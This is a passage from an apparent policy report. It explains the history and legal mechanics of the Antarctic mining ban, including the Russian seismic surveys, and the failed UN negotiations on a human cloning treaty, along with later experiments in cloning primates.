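The treaty states feared that a discovery would start a scramble in which countries with territorial claims issued licences and other governments ignored them. They expected rules to be easier to agree before anyone knew which sector held the oil. In 1977 they asked their citizens and companies not to explore while they worked on an agreement, and formal talks began in 1982. Malaysia and other developing countries argued at the United Nations that Antarctica's resources should belong to everyone, which gave the treaty states another reason to settle the matter among themselves. The same principle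 had contributed to the failure of the Moon Agreement.

### How the minerals convention would have worked

The talks ended in Wellington on 2 June 1988 with the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, usually called CRAMRA. Its preamble set out the main difficulty, which was that the rules had to be acceptable to states that claimed territory, states that recognised no claims, and the two superpowers, which recognised none but reserved the right to make their own.

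CRAMRA divided mining into three stages, with more control at each.

| Stage | What an operator could do | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting | Survey an area and take small samples, without deep drilling | Nobody; the operator's government gave nine months' notice |
| Exploration | Drill to find and measure particular deposits | Every member of a commission, to open the area; then a ten-member committee, to approve the operator's plan |
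| Development | Extract minerals | The same committee, after a further application |

Each area would have had its own committee of four claimant states, including any that claimed the area, and six other states, including the United States and the Soviet Union. To approve an operator's plan, the committee would have needed a two-thirds majority that included most of the claimants voting and most of the non-claimants. A claimant would therefore have had influence over mining in its sector without other states having to recognize its claim.

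CRAMRA also allowed no activity until states had enough information to judge that it would not do significant environmental damage. Operators would have been liable for damage even if they were not at fault, and exploration could not begin until the parties had agreed separate liability rules.

Any commission member could refuse to open an area to mining, so CRAMRA was close to a ban that states could lift one area at a time. Its defenders argued that it would make mining harder than it was under the existing treaty, which had no rules on it. Environmental groups replied that companies would start looking once a legal route to mining existed. CRAMRA was almost ideal for a state that valued the option to mine, because companies could find out what was there while governments put off deciding whether to allow extraction.

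CRAMRA could take effect only if all seven claimants joined, so any one of them could stop it by refusing.

### Australia and France refuse

On 28 January 1989 the *Bahía Paraíso*, an Argentine supply ship carrying tourists, ran aground near an American research station on the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked roughly 600,000 litres of diesel. Eight weeks later the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 40 million litres of crude oil. Both accidents showed how hard it was to clean up oil in cold, remote water, though neither ship was involved in Antarctic mining.

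Environmental groups were ready to use them. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition and its member groups campaigned for years for a "World Park Antarctica", according to MarineLink. Greenpeace had run its own Antarctic base since 1987 and publicised the rubbish that government stations left behind. In France, the ocean explorer and film-maker Jacques Cousteau collected more than a million signatures against CRAMRA. He also lobbied politicians in Paris and Washington.

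On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his country would not sign CRAMRA and would seek a ban on mining instead. He acted against officials' advice, according to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25*, and under pressure that included calls for a ban from the opposition politician John Howard. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined him that August. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, the two leaders argued that mining was incompatible with protecting a fragile region that scientists needed for monitoring global change.

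Australia also had little to lose from a ban. It exported coal and metals, and minerals from Antarctica would have competed with them. Its treasurer, Paul Keating, had objected that CRAMRA did not guarantee Australia royalties from mines in territory it claimed. A ban would keep foreign companies out of that territory and leave Australia's claim unchanged. But these interests can't fully explain the decision, because the officials who had spent six years defending them in the negotiations wanted Hawke to sign.

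The ban followed within two and a half years. In October 1989 the treaty states agreed to hold a special meeting on environmental protection. Its first session opened in Viña del Mar, Chile, in November 1990. Three more sessions in Madrid in 1991 produced the protocol, which the parties adopted on 4 October.

### What the resisting states stood to lose

New Zealand led the CRAMRA talks but dropped its support for the convention in early 1990. Britain, Japan and the United States supported it for longer. Britain had passed a law in 1989 so that it could ratify the convention.

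American policy was divided. CSIS cites a 1990 law, signed by President George H. W. Bush, that made it illegal for Americans to take part in Antarctic mining or finance it, and presents the law as part of a consistent policy going back to Nixon. But in 1991 the same administration refused to accept a permanent international ban and insisted on a withdrawal clause, according to Daily Maverick, a South African news site that has investigated Antarctic mining for several years. Its reason, that future generations should be free to decide, is an argument from option value. The demand delayed agreement that summer, although the United States had no plans to mine.

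Geologists knew of coal in the Transantarctic Mountains and iron ore in the Prince Charles Mountains, but other countries had plenty of both within reach of a port. Geologists also suspected that a large body of volcanic rock in the Dufek Massif might contain platinum. Newspapers had quoted an American estimate of 45 billion barrels of recoverable oil off part of the coast, but nobody had drilled a well to check it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, reported in 1989 that Antarctica had no known deposit worth mining. Nobody could confidently estimate the cost of extracting oil, because no company had produced it among icebergs as large as those in the Southern Ocean.

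Oil had also become much cheaper by the time states gave up mining. They had started negotiating a mining regime when oil was expensive and people feared it would run out, but the price fell below $15 a barrel in 1986 and stayed under about $20 for most of the next four years. If it had stayed above $30, the United States, Britain and Japan might well have resisted for longer. However, the talks in Chile opened in November 1990 even though oil had briefly reached about $40 after Iraq invaded Kuwait that August.

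### The ban and its exemption for science

Article 7 of the protocol exempts scientific research from the mining ban, but the protocol does not define such research. A geologist studying how the continent formed and a company looking for oil can use the same ship and equipment to make the same map.

Scientists and prospectors differ mainly in what they do with their results. The Antarctic Treaty requires states to make scientific observations freely available, whereas a prospector benefits from keeping them secret. CRAMRA would have let prospectors keep commercially valuable data confidential. In 1991 scientists set up a shared library of Antarctic seismic data, partly to show that their surveys were not disguised prospecting.

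The exemption also reduces what states give up under the ban. In the invented example, the option is valuable only because the state learns what the minerals are worth before it decides. Article 7 allows states to keep learning this through scientific research. But as they learn more, it becomes clearer which of them would gain from mining, and that makes the ban harder to maintain.

The protocol gives parties a strong way to challenge a survey. Under Articles 18 to 20, a party that thinks another has misread Article 7 can ask for consultations. If the two have not agreed on how to settle the dispute after 12 months, the complaining party can take the case to a tribunal of three arbitrators, or to the International Court of Justice if both states have accepted that court, and the other state cannot refuse. A tribunal's ruling is binding, but the tribunal may not decide who owns any part of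 Antarctica. Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the Seabed Treaty has a similar procedure.

### How the parties could lift the ban

For now, each of the 29 consultative parties can veto any change to the mining ban in Article 7. From 14 January 2048, fifty years after the protocol came into force, Article 25 also lets any consultative party require a review conference. A majority of the parties, including at least 20 of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991, must vote for an amendment there. Three quarters of the current consultative parties, including all 26, must then ratify it. An amendment to the mining ban must also contain binding rules on mining that protect the positions of claimants and non-claimants. If the amendment has not taken effect within three years, any party may give two years' notice that it is leaving the protocol.

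The voting rules will relax much less after 2048 than the three-quarters requirement suggests. An amendment will still need approval from all 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991, so the United States, Russia, China, Britain, Australia and France will all keep their vetoes. Only Bulgaria, Ukraine and Czechia, which gained their votes after 1991, will lose theirs. Three quarters of the current 29 consultative parties is 22, so the fraction will make no difference until there are at least 35 parties.

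The United States made this exit a condition of accepting the ban. It preserves some option value, because a state can veto an amendment but can't keep every other state in the protocol for ever. But a state can't use the exit by itself, because most of the parties, including 20 of the original 26, must first vote for an amendment. Even if a conference adopted one in 2048, the state could not give notice until 2051 or leave until 2053. It would then still be a party to the Antarctic Treaty, so it could not claim the land around its mine.

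The ban does not expire in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program traces the common belief in a "50-year ban" to the review provisions. Article 7 stays as it is if no state asks for a conference or if a conference fails to agree. Since 1991, a similar provision in the Antarctic Treaty has entitled any consultative party to call a review conference, and none has done so.

At the 2016 meeting, the consultative parties unanimously declared their "firm commitment to retain and continue to implement" the ban, in a resolution that the United States proposed (Maritime Professional, *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctic*, 2016). They passed another in Helsinki, Resolution 3 of 2023 (Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, *Final Report*). Daily Maverick (2024) objects that officials who correct the myth that the ban has an expiry date tend to exaggerate in the other direction, because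 the ban can still end and a single state can start the review. The objection is fair, though starting a review is by far the easiest part of the process.

### Russian surveys and the 500 billion barrels

Most of the suspicion about the mining ban concerns one Russian ship, the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*. It belongs to a polar survey firm owned by Rosgeo, the Russian state's mineral exploration company. The ship fires bursts of compressed air into the water, and the sound travels down into the seabed. Each boundary between layers of rock reflects some of the sound back to underwater microphones. Geologists can use the delays to map the layers and find places where oil or gas might have collected, but only drilling can show whether there is any.

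Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport* (2026) reviews 25 years of expedition reports from Rosgeo's survey firm. In 2010 the firm estimated that Antarctica had roughly 50 billion tons of oil and gas. In 2020 Rosgeo announced potential resources of 70 billion tons, or about 500 billion barrels. If all of this were recoverable oil, it would meet world demand of about 100 million barrels a day for nearly 14 years.

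Rosgeo's estimate of Antarctic oil and gas is much weaker than it sounds, because it combines the two fuels and comes from surveys alone. Geologists call oil "reserves" only if drilling has confirmed it and a company could extract it at a profit, and by that definition Antarctica has none. Rosgeo also had a reason to publish a large number, since it depends on the Russian government for work.

Accounts conflict about where the oil is supposed to be. The Maritime Executive's *UK's Parliament Probes Russian Oil Exploration in Antarctica* reported in 2024 that the surveys were believed to fall within Britain's claim, which is mostly in West Antarctica. According to Daily Maverick, the 2020 statement was about East Antarctica, in which case many of those alarmed in Britain had the right figure for the oil but placed it in the wrong sea.

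The evidence about the surveys' purpose is stronger. Since 2018 the firm's expedition reports have referred nearly 20 times to the oil, gas or mineral potential of the seas off Marie Byrd Land. In 2019 about 50 employees and associates met in St Petersburg to discuss that season's work in those seas. The work's stated objective was an "assessment of the mineral resource potential" of Antarctica and its surrounding seas.

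Russia says the surveys are scientific research, and its surveyors have contributed data to the shared seismic library, which supports that claim. Pavel Lunev, who used to run the survey firm and now heads Russia's Antarctic programme, says his expeditions follow the protocol. But a survey whose stated purpose is to assess oil potential is hard to call anything but prospecting, even if scientists can also use the data. If other states are right about Russia's aims, Russia is already breaking Article 7, even though it has not drilled a well.

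### A survey that ship trackers missed

In May 2026 Russia told the treaty meeting in Hiroshima that the ship *Karpinsky* had carried out seismic work between the Amundsen and Ross seas, and in the Bellingshausen Sea, during its 2024–25 expedition. The first area lies off Marie Byrd Land, the sector no country claims. But the ship's tracking signals had placed it in the Baltic, about 18,500 kilometres away, throughout that season.

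Daily Maverick infers that the ship faked its location while it prospected in secret. In September 2024 an Estonian official confirmed that the *Karpinsky* was broadcasting a false position in Tallinn, so its signals are unreliable. But the Estonian Navy told the same journalists that, according to its own surveillance, the ship had not left Russian waters since May 2024. The navy may be mistaken. Another possibility is that someone copied an old description into the Hiroshima report, because its wording is almost identical to that of the minutes of the 2019 meeting in St Petersburg.

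Nobody can establish where the ship was, even though Antarctica has the best inspection system of the four bans, because inspectors may board a ship only while it is loading or unloading there. A ship that surveys the open sea and goes home never has to let them aboard.

### Recent meetings and statements

The protocol requires each party to alert the others to any activity that affects the protocol's objectives, but according to Daily Maverick, no state submitted a paper at Hiroshima on the Russian surveys. The *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes the protocol's 35th anniversary and records a resolution urging governments to share more information about their activities, but mentions neither mining nor the *Karpinsky*. No state is known to have taken Russia to arbitration. A government that did so would risk losing, and a ruling in Russia's favour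 would confirm that such surveys count as science.

The other obstacle is the need for unanimity. *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that China and Russia blocked special protection for emperor penguins, which the overwhelming majority supported. Russia had done the same in Milan the year before. *Putin’s oil and gas man joins secretive Antarctic Treaty meeting in Milan* (Daily Maverick, 2025) reported that Lunev was in the Russian delegation there. Because the consultative parties must all agree, any of them can stop the others from permitting mining, but Russia can also stop them from condemning its surveys.

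Governments have been more willing to complain at home. The British Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee questioned ministers in May 2024 (*Oral evidence*, 2024). The committee later warned that the surveys could endanger the Antarctic environment and asked the government to set out measures against commercial mining there, according to Daily Maverick (2025). The *UK Antarctic Strategy to 2035* (2025) promises to uphold the ban and "challenge those who seek to undermine it". The strategy has only a sentence or two on countering mining, not the whole chapter Daily Maverick describes, and does not name Russia. In February 2026 Jim Risch, who chairs the US Senate's foreign relations committee, publicly accused Russia of violating Antarctic law.

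China's intentions are less clear. On a visit to Tasmania in 2014, Xi Jinping spoke of understanding, protecting and using Antarctica. Some translations gave the last verb as "exploit", but it could equally refer to fishing, tourism or research. China joined the unanimous resolution of 2016 supporting the mining ban. In 2025 it announced plans for a summer base in the unclaimed sector, where Russia also intends to reopen an old station, but neither plan is evidence of mining.

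An American proposal would damage the treaty more directly. In April 2026 the head of a satellite communications company argued in the Wall Street Journal that President Trump should claim Marie Byrd Land. Article IV forbids new claims, so the United States would have to break the treaty or leave it. Either would give other states less reason to respect the freeze on claims, on which the mining ban depends.

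### Would mining pay now?

CSIS cites a geologist's 2018 estimate that oil would have to cost more than $200 a barrel, or roughly $260 in 2026 money, before companies could profitably extract it in Antarctica. The Russian news site The Insider showed an oil price of 104.32, presumably in dollars a barrel, above Panov's November 2026 article *Oil on the water*. On those figures, the price would have to rise to about two and a half times that level. CSIS does not name the geologist or explain the estimate, so the figure is only a rough guide, but the conditions CSIS describes make a very high one plausible.

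To mine on land in Antarctica, a company would have to get through ice up to three miles thick to reach the rock. At sea, the ice around the continent covered 6.88 million square miles in September 2025 and shrank to about a seventh of that by February 2026. For much of the year, even heavy icebreakers can't get through it. In 2000 an iceberg nearly the size of Jamaica broke off, and a drilling platform could not survive a collision with even a much smaller one. Winds can exceed 100 miles an hour with little warning. South America is about 620 miles away and Africa about 2,360. At most about 5,000 people live in the region, even in summer, and a mining company would have to build its own port, airport and hospital.

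The legal obstacles would remain even if oil became expensive enough to justify drilling. Nobody can own the deposit, so a company that spent billions finding oil could not stop a rival from drilling beside it. Foreign inspectors could visit its installations at any time. American firms and banks would break American law by taking part. CSIS thinks the natural obstacles matter more because governments can't repeal them, though new technology could reduce them.

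A state-owned company might accept losses that a private one would not, particularly if its government feared being cut off from foreign oil. That applies less to Russia than to a large importer such as China or Japan. Russia has big undeveloped oil and gas fields in its own Arctic, closer to ports and customers, and nobody disputes its right to drill there. Russia may gain more from the Antarctic surveys themselves than from drilling. One aim listed in the survey firm's reports is to "increase Russia's presence" in the region, and if the parties ever negotiate mining rules, Russia will know more about the seabed than almost any other party.

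## Human reproductive cloning and the dispute over embryo research

The bans on weapons in orbit and on the seabed protected states from one another, and the Antarctic ban helped keep them from quarrelling over territory. Human cloning threatened no state, and governments banned it mainly because they thought it wrong. By 2001 nearly all of them agreed that nobody should create a cloned child. They still failed to agree on a treaty, because cloning a child begins with the same steps as a kind of medical research. Some governments valued that research, while others thought it as bad as cloning a child.

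### How nuclear transfer works

A skin cell contains nearly all the genes that built the body it came from, but most of them are switched off. In nuclear transfer, scientists put the cell's nucleus, which holds those genes, into an egg. Substances in the egg then reset the genes to roughly the state they have at conception. The procedure has five steps:

1. A technician draws the egg's own chromosomes out through a fine glass needle.
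2. The technician fuses the emptied egg with a cell from the animal to be copied, using an electric pulse, or injects the nucleus directly.
3. Electricity or chemicals start the egg dividing, as a sperm normally would.
4. Within about a week the egg becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells. The outer layer will form most of the placenta, and a cluster inside will form the body.
5. A vet or doctor places the blastocyst in the womb of a surrogate mother.

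The clone is not a perfect copy, because a few of its genes come from the egg. These genes lie outside the nucleus, in the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy.

*Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* dates the first success to 1952, when researchers produced frog embryos by this method, and the first cloned frogs to 1957. Mammals were much harder to clone. The Scottish team that cloned Dolly fused 277 udder cells with emptied sheep eggs. Only 29 of these grew well enough to transfer, and the team placed them in 13 ewes. One ewe became pregnant and had one lamb, a success rate of about 0.4% per fused egg.

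Research cloning stops after the fourth step. Scientists destroy the blastocyst by removing its inner cells, then grow those cells in a dish as embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body. In the late 1990s many researchers hoped to make replacement cells that carried a patient's own genes, so the immune system would not reject them. A laboratory doing this would need the same eggs, equipment and skills as one trying to produce a child, and would make the same kind of embryo; the only difference is that it would not put the embryo into a womb.

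### The first bans

Governments reacted to Dolly within months. In November 1997 UNESCO's member states unanimously adopted the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights*, whose Article 11 says that practices contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning, "shall not be permitted". The declaration, which the UN General Assembly endorsed a year later, did not address research cloning.

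The Council of Europe's binding protocol of 1998 forbids any attempt to create a person "genetically identical to another human being, whether living or dead". The *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) specifies that "identical" refers only to the genes in the nucleus, so the ban still covers a clone whose mitochondrial genes differ from the original's.

The drafters avoided the argument about embryos by letting each country define "human being" for itself. The Netherlands declared that it took the phrase to mean someone already born, which left cloned embryos outside the ban. But the protocol is part of the 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, and Article 18 of that treaty forbids creating embryos for research. Countries that wanted to allow research cloning therefore had a reason not to join either.

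The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) shows that 31 states had ratified the convention by November 2025. Britain and Germany had not signed it, so they could not sign the cloning protocol either. British officials considered the convention too strict about embryo research, while German critics thought it too permissive about research on patients who cannot consent.

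National laws also differ on which step in cloning is a crime. Germany's 1990 law forbids making a cloned embryo for any purpose. Britain decided in January 2001 to license research cloning, but that November a court ruled that its existing embryo law did not cover cloned embryos, because the law defined an embryo as a product of fertilisation. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation.

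The United States has never passed a federal ban on human cloning. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 to outlaw cloning for both reproduction and research, but the bill died in the Senate, where some senators were willing to ban only reproductive cloning. Several states passed their own laws.

The British act shows that lawmakers can separate reproductive cloning from research quite precisely, because placing an embryo in a womb is a definite action that a prosecutor can try to prove. The difficulty at the United Nations was that many governments, for moral reasons, did not want to separate the two.

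### Safety, dignity and identity

Governments could agree on the safety objection most easily because it did not depend on religion. Most cloned animals died before or soon after birth, some with enlarged organs or lungs that did not work. Nobody could find out whether cloning was safer in humans without risking the health of the women and children involved.

That argument would lose its force if cloning became as safe as ordinary fertility treatment. Some philosophers question it even while cloning is unsafe. A cloned child with a serious illness could not have been born healthy by another method, because a different method would have produced a different child. If the child's life is worth living, they argue, cloning has not harmed it. Their argument has little bearing on miscarriages or injuries to surrogate mothers. Many people would also say that a doctor who knowingly produces a sick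 child does something wrong if the parents could have had a healthy one with donated sperm, even if no particular child is worse off.

The Council of Europe objected to human cloning mainly on grounds of dignity. Its explanatory report says that cloning treats the child as an instrument of somebody else's purposes. Critics can reply that people already have children to gain an heir, save a marriage or provide a companion for an older child, and that most of them love the child anyway. The report covers such cases by saying that cloning would be unjustified even if nobody was using the child. The argument for the ban therefore doesn't depend on how cloners behave, but this also means that no evidence about the lives of cloned children could count against it.

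The report's other objection concerns identity. The report argues that a person's genes normally come from a random mixture that nobody chose, and that everyone has an interest in keeping it that way. Critics answer that identical twins share their nuclear genes and are plainly different people. A clone would probably resemble the original less than one twin resembles another, because it would develop in a different womb and grow up years later.

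However, twins start life together, and neither knows how the other will turn out. A clone would live among people who had already seen the life of the person it was copied from, and who might expect the same talents or fear the same illnesses. This worry applies even if genes do not determine character, as long as parents believe they do.

In *Human Rights Assumptions of Restrictive and Permissive Approaches to Human Reproductive Cloning*, Marks (2013) links the disagreement to the Human Genome Project, which raised both hopes that genetic manipulation would improve lives and fears of uncontrollable mutation.

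Human dignity was a more useful argument than safety for a permanent ban, but it was also more divisive, because if dignity begins with the embryo, research cloning violates it too.

### The narrow treaty and the wide one

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a UN treaty that would ban only reproductive cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* explains that the two governments did not expect a ban on research cloning to win enough support. The proposal was less strict than Germany's own law, which suggests that Germany cared more about getting a treaty than about spreading its own rules. In December 2001, the General Assembly set up a committee to prepare for negotiations.

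By late 2003 the delegates had spent two years on the question without beginning to negotiate a text. They had two rival proposals for the negotiators' mandate. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* (2002) lists the sponsors of each, and UN News (2003) describes the terms.

| | Costa Rica's proposal | Belgium's proposal |
|---|---|---|
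| Sponsors | 45 states, including the United States, Italy, Spain, Nigeria and the Philippines | 14 states, including Britain, China, Japan, Brazil and South Africa |
| Cloned births | Banned | Banned |
| Research cloning | Banned | Each state to ban it, suspend it or regulate it |

Belgium's proposal would have required some rules for research cloning and let a country like Germany keep its total ban, but supporters of Costa Rica's proposal still had reasons to refuse it. To a government that regarded an embryo as a human life, a treaty that let scientists make cloned embryos but banned implanting them would in effect require the destruction of human life. Some also argued that once laboratories held cloned embryos, nobody could be sure that none would be implanted. Nigeria's delegate objected that developing countries would have to supply the millions of embryos the research needed, and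 that the money for it should go to development.

Opponents of research cloning probably also had tactical reasons to reject the narrow treaty. Nearly everyone wanted to stop cloned births, and opponents could hope to use that consensus to win a wider ban. If they accepted the narrow treaty, they would lose this leverage and appear to approve of the research. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, the administration of George W. Bush campaigned hard for a total ban at the UN after failing to get one through Congress.

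On 6 November 2003 Iran proposed, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, that the UN's legal committee postpone its consideration of human cloning for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. A UN press release records that Belgium supported the delay because it thought a vote on the rival proposals would be divisive, and that Uganda belonged to the Islamic Conference but opposed the delay because it was also a sponsor of Costa Rica's proposal. France and Germany, which had suggested the treaty, voted for the delay.

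Costa Rica tried to get the full General Assembly to adopt its proposal that December. It gave up when it found it did not have the votes, according to CBS News, and the Assembly shortened the delay to one year. Both proposals came back in October 2004, and countries were divided in the same way. In November the committee avoided another close vote by abandoning the treaty and turning to a declaration based on an Italian text.

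### The declaration of 2005

The declaration asks states to ban every form of human cloning insofar as it is "incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Governments that oppose research cloning can read this as a total ban, while those that permit it can argue that their own research is compatible with human dignity. South Africa's delegate said the ambiguity was deliberate.

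The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 countries were absent, so fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it. The delegates' explanations afterwards, summarised by the United Nations (2005), show that the dispute had little to do with cloned births. India said it remained totally opposed to reproductive cloning but voted against the text because others might read it as forbidding all cloning. Britain, China and Belgium took much the same position, and Singapore said that states were still unanimous about banning cloned births.

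The votes are a poor guide to what each country allowed. Norway forbade both kinds of cloning at home, yet it voted against the declaration because it lacked consensus. Switzerland voted in favour although it had sponsored Belgium's proposal, and Spain, which had sponsored Costa Rica's, voted against after a change of government in 2004.

Each side blamed the other. Britain's delegate said the Assembly had lost a treaty on reproductive cloning because some states would not let others permit strictly controlled research. Costa Rica's delegate blamed a small group that had rejected any mention of human life.

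Exemptions had made the Seabed Treaty acceptable to both superpowers, but an exemption for research cloning could not make a cloning ban acceptable to all sides. Britain needed the exemption, but Costa Rica and the United States objected to it.

Failing to agree on a treaty also did the governments little harm, because a country that bans human cloning by itself loses nothing if its neighbours do not. A treaty would have helped mainly by extending the ban to countries without a law, where a doctor could set up a clinic. From 2008 to 2011 UNESCO examined whether the world needed a binding convention after all, but no convention followed.

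### Research cloning loses its importance

The negotiations took place when hopes for research cloning were highest. In February 2004 Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist, announced that he had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 he claimed to have made cells matched to individual patients. Both results were fraudulent. His team had used more than 2,000 human eggs without producing any cloned stem cell lines, and the journal *Science* retracted the papers in January 2006.

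Later that year, the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found a substitute. He and Kazutoshi Takahashi turned mouse skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes, and in 2007 his group and an American one did the same with human cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells can match a patient's genes and require neither an egg nor an embryo.

Scientists eventually got research cloning to work. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon obtained several lines of stem cells from cloned human embryos, using nuclei from fetal and infant skin cells. Among other improvements, the team added caffeine to stop the eggs from starting to develop too early. They did not try to start a pregnancy. In 2014 two other groups repeated the result with adult cells, including cells from a 75-year-old man. By then most laboratories preferred Yamanaka's method because it was cheaper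 and did not need women to donate eggs.

If the UN had negotiated a cloning treaty in 2010, Britain and its allies would have had less to lose from a total ban. But the negotiations might never have happened, because the fear that Dolly caused had faded. Governments that considered research cloning wrong would still have objected to a treaty that allowed it.

### From sheep to monkeys

Clonaid, a company founded by members of the Raelian religious movement, announced in December 2002 that a cloned girl named Eve had been born. It never allowed anyone to test her DNA. Doctors made similar claims in the following years without producing evidence. Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists.

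Experiments on monkeys give the best idea of what a human attempt would involve. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai announced the birth of two long-tailed macaques, the first primates cloned by Dolly's method. According to *Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models*, the team improved the embryos' growth with an enzyme and a drug that loosen the packing of the DNA and so help the egg reset its genes. These clones came from fetal cells. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, two babies were born and both died soon afterwards.

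The group then cloned five more monkeys from one whose genes it had edited to disturb its sleep. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reports that this took 325 embryos, transferred into 65 surrogates.

Rhesus monkeys were harder still to clone. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, report transferring 484 cloned embryos into 96 surrogates. Only 35 implanted, less than half the rate for embryos the team made by injecting sperm into eggs. Most of the cloned fetuses died at around 40 days, and the one monkey that was born lived for less than a day.

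| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Births | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 1996 | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long-tailed macaque, fetal cells, 2018 | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaque, adult cells, 2018 | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Rhesus monkey, usual method, 2024 | 484 | 96 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Rhesus monkey, replaced outer layer, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

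Liao and colleagues traced many of the losses to the placenta. Cells mark some genes with chemical tags that control whether the genes are active, and an embryo normally uses only the mother's or only the father's copy of certain genes. The tags covered 30% of the possible sites in the cloned embryos, compared with almost 40% in the fertilised ones, and both parents' copies of some of these genes were active. The clones' placentas were overgrown and contained calcium deposits.

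To get round this problem, the team replaced the inner cells of a fertilised blastocyst with those of a cloned one. The placenta developed mainly from the fertilised embryo and the monkey from the clone. The team transferred only 11 of these combined embryos to produce a healthy male, which was more than two years old when they wrote the paper.

One healthy monkey is too few to estimate the success rate reliably, and a human pregnancy might go better or worse. The method would also make the ethical problem worse for people who object to destroying embryos, because each attempt uses up a second, fertilised embryo. The method has not been shown to work with adult cells, which most people who wanted to copy themselves would have to use.

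Still, cloning a child is much closer to feasible than it was in 1997. A determined team with enough eggs and surrogates could probably attempt it with existing techniques. The safety objection remains very strong because nearly all the cloned monkey embryos died.

### Who would want a cloned child

Most of the people whom cloning could help have another way to get what they want.

| Who might want a clone | What it would offer | Permitted substitute |
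|---|---|---|
| A couple in which one partner has no sperm or eggs | A child related to one of them, with no donor's nuclear genes | Donated sperm or eggs |
| Two women | A child with one partner's genes whom the other could carry | Donated sperm |
| A couple likely to pass on a serious disease | A child without the combination of genes that causes it | Screening of embryos, or a donor |
| Parents of a dead child | A child with the same genes | None |
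| A family with a sick child | A donor of matching tissue | Registered donors, or a sibling selected by embryo screening |

The parents of a dead child are the exception, but a clone would be a new baby with the dead child's genes. Clones can differ from the original even in appearance. The first cloned cat, born in 2001, had a different coat from the calico she was copied from, because some features of a calico's coat arise by chance as the embryo grows. Companies now sell cloned dogs for about $50,000, and few owners buy them.

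It is hard to estimate how many people would choose cloning if it were safe and legal, because the danger and the law discourage them from asking. Clonaid claimed to have a long list of customers, but it had an obvious reason to say so. The market would probably be small, since people have alternatives to cloning. No army wanted clones and no large industry expected to profit from them, so governments faced few opponents when they banned cloned births.

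### Bodies without awareness

Cloning could be much more valuable as a source of organs for transplant. More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ, and those who receive one must take drugs to stop their immune systems from attacking it. An organ with the patient's own nuclear genes would largely avoid that problem. But getting a whole heart or liver from a clone would require growing a body, and killing a cloned person for organs would be murder.

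*Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine* (Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi, 2025) proposed getting round this by using stem cells to grow human and animal "bodyoids", bodies with no possibility of consciousness or perception. These might provide organs, replace animals in experiments and supply meat. The three Stanford researchers acknowledged that the scientific problems were unsolved and the ethical concerns substantial, particularly for human bodies.

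In March 2026, Wired's *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow ‘Organ Sacks’ to Replace Animal Testing* reported that the company R3 Bio planned to grow monkey organs together in a structure without a brain. Greely told the magazine that people would probably accept that a being with no brain could not feel pain, but he expected many to find the idea disgusting.

MIT Technology Review then reported that R3's founder, John Schloendorn, had privately promoted a more extreme plan. According to Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies*, the plan was to create brainless human clones that might one day receive the brains of old or sick people. The company denied that Schloendorn had ever spoken of surrogates carrying such clones and called allegations that it intended to create them "categorically false". His co-founder, Alice Gilman, said the team reserved the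 right to discuss such hypothetical ideas.

Jose Cibelli, who was among the first scientists to try cloning human embryos, pointed out that nobody has an artificial womb, so a woman would have to agree to carry an abnormal fetus. Surgeons also cannot reconnect a transplanted brain to a spinal cord. Growing organs is more realistic than replacing the whole body, but still far from practical.

The existing bans would apply unevenly to such a body. A law like Germany's, which forbids making the cloned embryo, would stop the project at the start. Laws that punish only implantation would stop it as long as it needed a surrogate, but not if someone built an artificial womb. Britain has a separate rule that would prevent this use of an artificial womb, because it forbids keeping a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Under the Council of Europe's protocol, whether the project is legal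 could depend on whether a country considers a body without a brain to be a "human being".

The arguments for the ban would also change. A body that could never be aware would have no identity to protect and no childhood for other people's expectations to distort. But it would exist only as an instrument, which is what the Council of Europe said it feared. Anyone who thinks every human body has dignity would find this worse than cloning a child, but there might be no victim if dignity requires a mind.

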